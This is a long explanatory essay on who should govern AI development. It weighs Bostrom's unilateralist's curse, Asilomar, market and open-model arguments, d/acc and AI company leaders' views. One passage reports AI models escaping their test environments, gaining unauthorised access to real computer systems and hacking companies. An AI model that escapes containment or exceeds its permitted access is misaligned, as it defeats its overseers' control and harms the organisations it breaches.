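A founder who starts a company to beat a less careful rival also adds one more company that could make a fatal mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain the mathematics of this problem.

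Suppose several developers could each release a dangerous model. All of them want what is best for the world, and each judges independently whether release would do more good than harm. The model gets out as soon as one of them decides in favour, so the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. If release would in fact be harmful, and each developer has a probability p of wrongly thinking otherwise, the probability that at least one of N developers releases it is:

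P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The table shows what happens if each developer has a 5 percent chance of getting it wrong, first when anyone can act alone and then when a majority has to agree.

| Number of developers | Harmful release if anyone can act alone | Harmful release if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 64% | About 1 in 2 billion |

Nobody in this model is greedy or reckless. A large group's average estimate of an action's value tends to be accurate, but its highest estimate gets less accurate as the group grows. When anyone can act alone, the highest estimate determines whether someone acts.

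The first column of results gives some support to keeping AI among a few, since three developers are safer than twenty and one is safer than three. Bostrom and colleagues note that letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards acting. But that person would still be wrong 5 percent of the time, while a majority of three would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time and a majority of twenty almost never. So the best arrangement is a large group with a shared veto. A few rival companies that can each do as they like are worse than a single company, and adding a fourth careful company would raise the risk from 14 to 19 percent.

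A shared veto is different from giving each developer a veto. If any one of twenty developers could block a project, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a good one, the group would block good projects 64 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. Majority voting guards against both blocking good projects and approving bad ones.

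One in two billion is far too optimistic, because it holds only if developers make mistakes independently. AI executives read the same research, hire from the same pool and stand to make money from going ahead. If there is a 2 percent chance that they are all wrong for the same reason, a vote among them cannot bring the risk below 2 percent, however many vote. Adding people with different interests and blind spots would help, as long as they are right more than half the time.

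Bostrom and colleagues discuss who should have a vote but don't settle the question. The simplest answer is everyone able to carry out the project. This skews the vote towards enthusiasts, since people who think the project is a bad idea may never acquire the ability to carry it out. In AI, for example, people who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build seldom end up running a company that is trying to build it. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine a project that two of three capable actors favour but almost all of the millions of people affected oppose, and suggest that it might be morally better to let everyone affected vote.

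A developer could also correct for the curse without consulting anyone, by demanding stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, if there is only one developer, it should go ahead whenever it estimates a benefit above zero. With two developers, each should wait until the estimate exceeds about half of its typical error, and with four, until it exceeds the full typical error. A company that followed this advice would sometimes hold back even when it judged that acting would be beneficial. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do these calculations in practice.

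An obvious objection is that society owes a lot to people who acted without permission. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out and published how a hydrogen bomb functions because its staff thought secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. The blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends such people. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra defiance did them good. Ellsberg is also a poor model for someone building a dangerous AI, because he gave the public information it could use to decide for itself.

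### Asilomar, where the scientists decided

Bostrom and colleagues give one example of scientists agreeing to act together. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In mid-1974, American researchers led by Paul Berg called for a halt to certain experiments until scientists could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed on guidelines that let most of the research resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

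Asilomar has become the standard precedent for experts who want to govern themselves. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, the think tank behind the later superintelligence statement, held an AI conference there, and the participants drew up the Asilomar AI Principles.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and democracy at Harvard, thinks the 1975 Asilomar meeting is a bad model. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), written with Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, she argues that the scientists defined the problem too narrowly. They focused on accidental escapes of organisms from laboratories, which they knew how to prevent, and set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. When companies later planted genetically modified crops in open fields, many people raised concerns that the meeting had not addressed.

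Jasanoff's criticism would apply even if every scientist at Asilomar had been wise and public-spirited, because they made the most important decision, which risks to discuss, before anyone else could take part. Bostrom's technocrats would blame the European fight over modified crops on too much public involvement, while Jasanoff argues that the public was involved too late.

Asilomar is a weak precedent for AI companies in other ways too. The biologists gave up some months of research, whereas an AI company that stops could lose billions of dollars and its place in the market. The US government also paid for much of the research and soon required the scientists it funded to follow its own guidelines. Nor did the scientists decide alone in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted some of the work, had a board of residents examine it, and then allowed it with extra safeguards.

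### Building for everyone without asking them

Some catastrophists have tried to separate who builds a superintelligence from whose values it follows. The best-known proposal is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he described a goal that a small team could give an AI without imposing the team's values on the world.

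If you want a diamond and ask for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, a good helper would give you box B, because you would ask for it if you knew. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to apply the same reasoning to all of humanity. As LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes him, it would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were", and then look for the wishes they still had in common. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly all humans might want not to be turned into paperclips.

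Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list in 2004 that switching on the AI, which was not supposed to be a benevolent ruler, would express the collective will of humankind, and that humankind might then choose to rewrite or replace the AI.

This largely answers the fear that a few programmers would impose their own values. But it is not public participation, because nobody asks the public anything. The AI would count what it predicts you would want after much learning and reflection, and you might reject that prediction if you saw it. A devout person, for example, might not accept that they would lose their faith if they knew more. The small team would also have to decide whose wishes count, what "more the people we wished we were" means, and what to do when people disagree.

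No one knew how to build it either. LessWrong's older page on the idea lists two main problems, the enormous technical difficulty and the possibility that human values would not converge even after extrapolation. According to the page, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. Arbital presents the proposal as something to attempt only if you are extremely confident that you can align an AI with complicated goals.

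Some still think an AI might judge people's interests better than those people do. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI's Dean Ball says it is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles to expect that humans will hand decisions to AI, though he adds that not everyone who expects this thinks it's good.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

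By the autumn of 2026, staff at the leading companies were arguing about a concrete version of Bostrom's question. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. Some want to keep new frontier models inside the companies, which could still sell products based on them for business, science or mathematics. Others want to stop training new models altogether.

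Both groups fear the same thing, but their proposals would have opposite effects on power. If the companies stop training, nobody gets the stronger models. If they keep training but stop releasing, a few companies have an intelligence that nobody else can use and outsiders can hardly examine.

Something like the second arrangement already exists. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic was using heavily in August for coding and other internal work but had no plans to release. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to release, and it did not give danger as the reason for keeping this one internal.

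Restricting a model to internal use may not be safe either, because keeping the public from using it does not protect them if it can escape during testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that models had broken out of their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Fortune, 2026). Mills attributes some of the industry's worst incidents, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, to unreleased models.

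Anthropic made a similar point in its reply to Mills. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson said, adding that the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In their replies, neither company offered outsiders a part in the decision.

Several staff told Mills that they feared their executives would choose profits over safety, or that the executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Staff who believe this and still want to keep the models internal would be leaving the most powerful AI in the world with people they distrust. They might think that releasing it would be even worse.

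People also still use the reasoning of 2015. An insider quoted in another Fortune article, from September 2026, said that more senior employees were more concerned about the danger, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

### Catastrophists who turn to the public

Other people with the same fears have concluded that the companies should not be making these decisions at all. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which said that decisions such as whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop.

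More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Musk signed too, the same month he started a new AI company, xAI. No major company paused. The letter was vague about what should replace the unelected leaders. It mentioned regulators, outside experts and policymakers, but not a vote or a citizens' assembly.

Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon all signed the institute's October 2025 statement, which gave the public a more definite role. The proposed ban on superintelligence would be lifted only with both scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. Requiring both makes a reckless decision less likely, but it also makes humanity more likely to miss out on a superintelligence that was in fact safe. The vetoes in Bostrom's model involve the same trade-off.

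Yudkowsky himself has moved furthest from the idea of a small, careful team. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone no matter who built it, so it wouldn't help for a careful team to get there first. They call for an international treaty to stop the race everywhere. Governments would monitor concentrations of advanced chips, perhaps as few as nine of the best ones from 2024. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer and use military force against anyone who went ahead anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares urge ordinary readers to contact their representatives and to protest.

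The treaty would be strict and leave little room for public participation. It resembles the stronger policing and global governance that Bostrom described in 2019, and some of the governments enforcing it would not answer to voters. But it would take the decision away from the developers. In a democracy, an elected government would have to sign the treaty and could later withdraw, so the public would have a form of binding power. Members of the US Congress have since introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

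It isn't clear how many of these catastrophists would accept the public's decision if it went against them. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably think that a referendum in favour of superintelligence was a vote for everyone's death. They don't face this problem now, because polls such as the Future of Life Institute's show that most Americans want to wait. Some catastrophists may believe that the public has a right to decide, while others may just see giving it a say as the most promising way to slow development.

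Fear of catastrophe gives developers a reason to keep control among a few only if they also believe that somebody will build the technology regardless, that their own group is safer than the alternatives, and that no outside authority could act in time. Acting on the first belief can make it true, since each new company makes the race harder to stop. The second is hard to believe when so many people hold it about themselves. Musk feared Hassabis, Musk's own co-founders feared him, and each of them thought his own project would be the responsible one. The third is the most plausible, because treaties usually take years and AI is advancing in months.

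Someone who holds all three beliefs has a reason to let a few people control how dangerous systems are built and who can use them. But the danger of extinction is not a reason to let those same people choose an AI's values or keep the profits.

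## What do techno-optimists want in place of political control?

Developers who expect AI to go well can't use the risk of extinction to justify keeping voters and governments out of decisions about AI, so they need a different argument. Techno-optimists think that faster technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that restricting it is usually the larger danger. They tend to oppose political control of AI, but they disagree about what should replace it. Some think markets already let people decide. Others want to spread power by giving everyone an advanced AI of their own, and a few distrust mass politics altogether.

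### Adoption as consent

The best-known case for leaving decisions to the market is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). He starts from an ordinary sale, in which "Willing buyer meets willing seller" and both gain or the exchange doesn't happen. He adds the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central body can collect the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is scattered among millions of people. For example, parents and pupils soon notice whether an AI tutor helps, while a parliament would have to guess. If it doesn't help, they stop paying, and the company has to improve or close.

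On this view, people decide about AI every day by choosing whether to use it. This has advantages over voting. A minority can keep using a product that the majority dislikes, and someone who regrets a choice can reverse it without waiting for an election. The argument also doesn't depend on developers being good people. Andreessen writes that markets "do not require people to be perfect, or even well intentioned".

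Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023) rejects that description in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and the manifesto's list of enemies supports Meyer. It includes "statism", central planning and "vetocracy", a system in which so many groups can block a project that little gets built. Andreessen also believes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and he calls deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Someone who believes this can hardly accept even a fair and well-informed vote to slow AI down. But although Andreessen opposes a universal basic income, he sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, so a legislature could still redistribute some of the gains.

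The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints", and the first is @BasedBeffJezos, the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped found effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that took shape in 2022. Its early posts treat technological growth almost as a law of physics. On this view, the universe favours forms of life and intelligence that capture more energy, so nobody can stop the acceleration and people may as well help it along. This is hard to reconcile with the market argument, which justifies AI by buyers' choices and so implies that buyers could in principle refuse it. If growth is inevitable, neither buyers nor voters are deciding anything.

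The question of consent came up again in November 2026. *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei admitted "no one" had elected him, and presents him as explaining why voters shouldn't decide AI's future. A defender of markets would say that nobody voted for the smartphone either, and people who don't want AI can choose not to use it.

### People who never chose the product

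Declining to use AI protects you only from the effects of your own use. O'Sullivan describes several effects it can't prevent. In Amazon warehouses, handheld devices set workers' routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and automatically fire those who fall behind. Amazon chose that system, and a worker can refuse it only by quitting. Border agencies use AI to judge from asylum seekers' voices and expressions whether they are telling the truth. Residents of Boxtown, a working-class and largely Black part of Memphis, breathe air pollution from Elon Musk's AI company whether or not they have ever used its chatbot. O'Sullivan puts that pollution at 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other hazardous pollutants.

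The problem is most obvious with superintelligence. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres imagines a fertiliser company in Toronto announcing a new compound that might detonate and kill everyone in North America. People there could not protect themselves by refusing to buy it.

Widespread use of AI also doesn't always mean that people approve of it. Torres cites a survey by the jobs site Glassdoor in which the share of American employees with a favourable view of AI fell from 81 percent in 2019 to 43 percent, although far more of them were using it by then. Managers usually choose the software their employees use. Outside work, someone can find a chatbot useful and still want the government to regulate the company that makes it.

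Andreessen answers some of this by citing the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of the value it produces and the rest goes to society. He also concedes that it is "undoubtedly true" that machines take some choices away from people, but thinks the freedom that comes with material abundance more than makes up for it. Both replies could be correct, but they defend technology by its results, and a person can benefit from something without having consented to it. An average gain for society also doesn't show that the people of Boxtown are better off.

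Economists usually recommend taxes, liability or regulation to deal with harm to bystanders, and all three require a government to act. Ovadya and colleagues favour a public vote when a decision affects third parties, people can't reasonably opt out and the stakes are high. These are almost exactly the conditions under which buying a product can't count as consent. The market argument is therefore strongest for decisions that hardly anyone wants to put to a vote, such as a chatbot's tone, and weakest for the decision whether to build superintelligence.

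### A superintelligence for everyone

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, offers people more than the choice to buy. In a July 2025 letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he promised to put superintelligence in people's hands "to direct it towards what they value in their own lives". He made the case at much greater length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026, arguing against letting either an AI or "a small set of experts who control it" choose humanity's future.

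He reasons that people want different things, so no single AI could be benevolent to all of them. He thinks each person should instead have an agent that pursues that person's goals, and that billions of agents would keep one another in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he argues that one person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, people would find and fix the weaknesses.

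This would let each user choose their AI's values, so no company or citizens' assembly would have to write one set of rules for everybody. Masley, who worries about majorities imposing a way of life, would have less to fear from this arrangement than from a vote. But Meta would still set what Zuckerberg calls "important legal and safety boundaries", and somebody would still have to decide what happens when two users give their agents conflicting goals.

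The lawyer example also works only if the lawyers are equally good. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that Zuckerberg compares one person having superintelligence with everyone having it, and never discusses broad but unequal access. His own plan makes unequal access likely, because Meta would offer a free version and auction extra computing power, so that people use the capacity for "whatever people collectively find most valuable". In an auction, that means whatever people will pay the most for, so a billionaire could buy far more superintelligence than a cleaner, even though each has one vote.

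Another weakness is that defence may be harder than attack. Zuckerberg is less confident about defending against biological weapons than against hacking. He proposes controlling dangerous materials and developing treatments faster. He also says the strategy should change if harmful examples begin to appear, but with an engineered disease the first example could be a catastrophe.

Meta does promise jobs, investment in schools and protection from higher energy prices to people who never chose its products but live near its data centres. In Richland Parish, Louisiana, where it is building a large data centre, teachers received a $50,000 bonus out of the extra tax revenue. Meta calls these arrangements "community compacts", but the letter describes only what communities would receive and doesn't give them a right to refuse the data centre.

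It also doesn't give voters much influence over the speed of development. Zuckerberg warns that delaying American models by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. He would let the government see new models during training so it can fix security weaknesses, but he doesn't want this to delay their release. He says nobody, including himself, should be the sole decision-maker, and gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. Those directors answer to shareholders, and the letter acknowledges that Meta is a founder-controlled company.

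### What an open model gives people

Some techno-optimists would go further and give people the models themselves. Training a model produces billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it behaves. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model without the developer's permission and train it further to change its behavior.

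Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who led research at Meta until late 2025, has for years made a political case for open models. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants. He argues that if a few companies controlled all the assistants, they would endanger democracy and cultural diversity, and that open models would let many groups build assistants in their own languages and with their own values. He also thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown, which makes openness look much less risky.

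An open model gives its users real power. The developer can't take it back, raise its price or read what they type into it on their own machines. Someone who dislikes the model's values can change them in their own copy without petitioning anyone, which gives them more power than being consulted would.

But it gives them no part in collective decisions. The developer still decides whether to build a model, which data to train it on, when to publish it and whether to publish the next one. Very few people could afford to train a rival. Publication also limits what everyone else can decide later, since no parliament can recall millions of copies of a model that turns out to be dangerous. In an open release, one company makes a decision for the whole world, which is the situation Bostrom and colleagues described in their account of the unilateralist's curse.

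*The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a blog post criticising Zuckerberg's letter, compares his plan to having "a terminal to the king's computer". The post also says he presents a false choice between central control and distribution by Meta, because governments could require independent audits, hold companies liable for harm or pay for public research. The comparison fits an agent that runs on Meta's servers but fits less well a model that people can download and keep, so its accuracy depends largely on which models Meta publishes.

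### Whether Meta releases its strongest models

Meta used to be the leading American publisher of open models. In the July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. A year later, Zuckerberg promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon", which implies that Meta had stopped.

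Meta has since kept that promise. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a personal computer, on the day it published the letter. On 15 October it released a much larger one. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says this model can run at home on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Few households own such machines, but several cloud companies also offer the model.

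Muse Spark Open was not Meta's best model, however. Lambert (2026) notes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that days earlier the company had unveiled Muse Wonder, a closed model that scored close to the best from OpenAI and Google. He thinks the open model is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and Meta had already released version 1.3. The licence also requires companies that earn more than $20 million a month to make a separate agreement with Meta, and everyone to accept Meta's rules on acceptable use, although Lambert expects many people to ignore the terms.

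Holding back the strongest model may well be prudent, but it fits poorly with Zuckerberg's theory of safety. He argues that superintelligences will keep each other in check if everyone has one, and that the most dangerous scenario is companies training powerful models and keeping "them for themselves". Meta can still sell access to Muse Wonder while keeping it closed, but people who want a model Meta can't withdraw or alter have to accept a weaker one, which may not be much of a check on a stronger one.

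The best open models, which people can download, now come from China. Lambert writes that without Muse Spark Open and a model from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would outperform the best Western one. So an American who wants the strongest open model depends on companies that American voters have no power over.

Critics disagree about whether openness is the problem. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times, and he asked why anyone thought they could control something far more capable. He wants governments to pause advanced AI. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, thinks Zuckerberg is right about open-source AI but objects that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's. PPC Land observes that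 the letter never mentions advertising, which brought Meta $59 billion in a single quarter. Meta's commercial interest is a good reason to check what it releases, but it doesn't refute the argument for spreading power.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but takes the dangers of AI more seriously. His essay *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to the manifesto, proposes "d/acc", short for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, Buterin complains that both optimists and catastrophists have too many plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

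Buterin's alternative depends on whether technology favours attack or defence. People can protect themselves when defence is easy, but when attack is easy they need a strong authority to protect them, and that authority may abuse its power. Buterin therefore wants to speed up inventions that help defenders, such as vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and encryption, before more dangerous inventions arrive. In terms of Bostrom's urn, this means drawing the protective balls first, so that a black ball does less damage and there is less need for the global policing Bostrom thought it would require.

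Somebody still has to decide which inventions count as defensive. An AI that finds weaknesses in software helps whoever uses it first, whether they want to repair the software or break into it. It is also unclear whether any defence would work against a superintelligence. Buterin takes this problem seriously, and in a follow-up essay in January 2025 he proposed a form of control that most techno-optimists would reject. The world would be able to cut its available computing power by 90 percent or more for a year or two at a critical moment. In one version, the largest AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week.

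That would give international bodies binding power over the pace of AI, with voters influencing them only indirectly. Buterin also ran a series of informal polls asking his social media followers whether they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let a single group monopolise it. He varied the group from poll to poll, naming companies, governments and international bodies, and a majority chose the delay every time. His followers don't represent the general public, but they liked technology, and most of them still preferred waiting to trusting one group.

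### Thiel's distrust of mass politics

In a 2009 essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. He hoped technology would let people escape politics, through the internet, outer space and settlements at sea. He ended by suggesting that the fate of the world might depend on a single person who builds the "machinery of freedom". After readers objected to his remarks about women voters, he replied that he didn't want to take away anyone's vote, but had little hope that voting would make things better.

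*Sociology and the Politics of AI* (Gane and Burrows, 2026) revisits *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book in the same tradition. The book predicted that digital technology would let talented and wealthy people escape the control of nation-states. Thiel wrote a preface for a later edition.

More recently, Thiel has warned against world government. In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, recordings of which reached the press, he used the Antichrist to describe a ruler who would win total power by promising to save people from catastrophe. He said such a ruler could exploit the fear of AI, among other fears, and named Yudkowsky as the kind of person he had in mind. Thiel thinks a global body strong enough to stop AI everywhere would be more dangerous than AI.

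Even without the theology, there is a serious worry that a body able to inspect every data centre on Earth and use force against those who disobeyed would be hard to remove if it abused its power, and that there would be nowhere to flee. Catastrophists who favour an international treaty have to explain what would restrain its enforcers. But the worry applies to only one kind of political control, since neither a national law nor a treaty that elected governments can leave creates a world ruler. Escaping from politics is also much easier for a billionaire than for most people, who would have to live with whatever those who escaped had built.

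Thiel is an investor who doesn't run a frontier AI company, and no survey has measured how many developers agree with him. His views matter mainly because they show that a techno-optimist can distrust voters themselves. Andreessen's market argument and Zuckerberg's letters don't depend on that distrust.

### Do optimists and catastrophists share a premise?

Several critics think that optimists and catastrophists agree, despite their quarrel, that the people building AI know best. O'Sullivan argues that by predicting catastrophe, developers have cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", whom everyone else must trust. He says their claim that AI is inevitable makes the public's wishes seem irrelevant. "When tech leaders say we can't stop progress," O'Sullivan writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us." He wants citizens' assemblies with real authority over uses such as facial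 recognition, and points out that people debate transport policy without understanding engines.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru trace the agreement to a common ideology. In a 2024 paper, they used the name TESCREAL for a cluster of seven movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics and lead people to build AGI in pursuit of a utopia. They would prefer AI systems with well-defined tasks, which engineers can test. In a Truthdig article, Torres argues that AI company heads promise democracy will flourish after superintelligence arrives but won't let people decide now whether to build it.

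*Unchained* treats effective accelerationists and their opponents as two branches of one Silicon Valley ideology that tends towards authoritarianism. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, urges the public to reject any AI firm's plans for how AI will serve people.

The camps compare as follows.

| Camp | Distrusts | Would empower | Leaves to the public |
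|---|---|---|---|
| Market optimists (Andreessen) | Regulators, planners, credentialed experts | Buyers, sellers and investors | What to buy and use |
| Supporters of wide access (Zuckerberg, LeCun) | Any company or government with a monopoly | Individual users | What each person's own AI does |
| Defensive accelerationists (Buterin) | Small groups with hidden power | People able to protect themselves | How to use defensive tools |
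| Opponents of mass politics (Thiel) | Electorates and world government | Founders and people able to leave | Very little |
| Catastrophists who want a careful builder | Reckless rivals | A small, trusted team | Little until the danger has passed |
| Catastrophists who want a ban | All developers of superintelligence | Governments acting together | Whether to build it, through elections |

Parts of the optimists' writing support the critics. Andreessen promises to "explain to people captured by these zombie ideas that their fears are unwarranted", and attributes those people's "mistaken values" to resentment. This is a much harsher form of the deficit model that the UCL researchers found among scientists. Thiel's hope for a single person who builds the machinery of freedom sounds much like the catastrophists' hope for a careful team that gets there first. Zuckerberg writes a lot about power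 for individuals, but even he leaves it to the companies to decide how much computing power AI systems may use to improve themselves.

Other passages also contradict the critics. Zuckerberg explicitly rejects rule by a small set of experts. Andreessen attacks experts who are "unelected, and unaccountable", and wants the people with "actual information" to decide. Buterin criticises both camps for trusting small groups. The catastrophists who campaign for a ban, including Aguirre, want to take the decision away from the developers.

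The evidence also has gaps. O'Sullivan's examples of reluctant guardians are mostly people who warn of catastrophe while building AI, such as Altman and Musk, so they show little about optimists who dismiss the warnings. Torres relies heavily on guesses about motive, citing Thiel's pause when an interviewer asked him whether the human race should survive, and Altman's decision to sign up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain. But a person could want to live forever as a computer program and still respect an election. Torres also goes too far in writing that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked the public for its opinion. Anthropic, for one, has consulted people about its chatbot's rules, though not about whether to build superintelligence.

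Torres's stronger evidence is about OpenAI's conduct. In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, but no such board exists.

Most optimists, and the catastrophists who run AI companies, think developers may go ahead without the public's permission, but they give different reasons. These catastrophists believe they are more careful than their rivals, so evidence of their own poor judgement ought to trouble them. Such evidence wouldn't trouble Andreessen, because he expects markets to work even when the people in them are foolish or selfish. He would have to change his mind if AI seriously harmed people who had never agreed to use it and had no way to refuse it through the market.

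## Who do the heads of the leading AI companies say should decide?

The heads of the leading AI companies rarely claim in public that they alone should decide AI's future. They disagree about who should decide, which decisions that should cover, and how soon it should happen. Most name governments or individual users, while some people in the industry expect or want AI itself to end up in charge.

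### "No one. Honestly, no one"

In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast by CBS on 16 November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. According to Fortune (2025), he had just called himself "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" and had given this as one reason he supported regulation. Amodei was arguing for more outside control, although Bolt cited the exchange a year later in a case against letting voters decide.

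Saying so committed him to very little. CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, so the companies were largely policing themselves.

Amodei became more specific in 2026. By June he wanted governments to be able to block dangerous AI systems, as Wheatley reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power* (2026). In September he told CBS, in a clip posted by the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026), that it had "always been very strange that this technology is being built by a private company" and that the government and the public needed a stake.

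The interviewer, Jo Ling Kent, then asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government, and he answered, "To the right combination of governments." When she asked whether he would hand over the company, he backed away from the idea. The News International's *Dario Amodei reveals who he would trust with control over AI* (2026) quotes him as preferring "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments. Lovely's longer excerpt includes his remark that this would be "the work of years".

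Amodei's reason was that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He was worried about the misuse of power, and did not claim that voters are foolish. But joint governance would leave voters far from the decisions, because they would elect governments, which would form a coalition to oversee the companies. Voters in one country could not dismiss the coalition if they disliked what it did. Amodei also did not say who would choose "the right combination".

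### Who writes the AI's values

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei how anyone should set the principles in the constitution that Claude, Anthropic's AI, follows. Anthropic's staff write that constitution and can change it at any time, even though systems like Claude may soon run much of the economy.

Amodei described three "loops". In the smallest, Anthropic trains a model, dislikes something about it and edits the constitution, occasionally publishing a new version for comment. In the next, rival companies publish their own constitutions, critics compare them, and each company has a "soft incentive" to copy the best parts. The largest loop brings in the rest of society. Anthropic had tried this once, working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to poll people and adopting some of their suggestions. Amodei thought this would be harder now because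 the constitution has changed from a list of dos and don'ts, which people can add to one at a time, to a set of principles that have to fit together.

He then raised what he called a "crazy idea", that a legislature could require every AI model's constitution to open with the same section, which would take precedence over anything the company added. That would give elected representatives binding power over an AI's values. He rejected the idea almost at once as "too rigid", and said he wouldn't involve representative government today "because the legislative process is so slow". He answered "Maybe" to his own question about whether there might be a much less heavy-handed version.

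Slowness is a good objection to having a parliament edit all of Claude's constitution, since Anthropic may need to correct it whenever a new model misbehaves. It is less of a problem for a short list of fundamentals. The constitution already includes a few fixed limits, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons, and a law to the same effect wouldn't need frequent updates. People usually see it as an advantage that a national constitution is difficult to change.

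Patel liked competition between constitutions but pointed out that no real constitution works this way, since a supreme court doesn't gauge public opinion and amend the text to match. He compared the idea to libertarian plans for charter cities that compete for residents. Amodei found that vision "in some ways compelling" but expected it to go wrong in unforeseen ways, and concluded that a mixture of all three loops was needed.

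The case for competition between constitutions resembles Andreessen's defence of markets and has the same weakness. Customers who dislike Claude's values can switch to another company's AI, but job applicants don't have that choice when an employer uses Claude to screen them.

Amodei would probably say that this exaggerates how much the constitution decides. He told Patel that Claude should mostly do what people ask and refuse only when a request is dangerous or would harm someone. If so, the user's wishes matter more than the company's in most conversations, though the company still decides what counts as harm.

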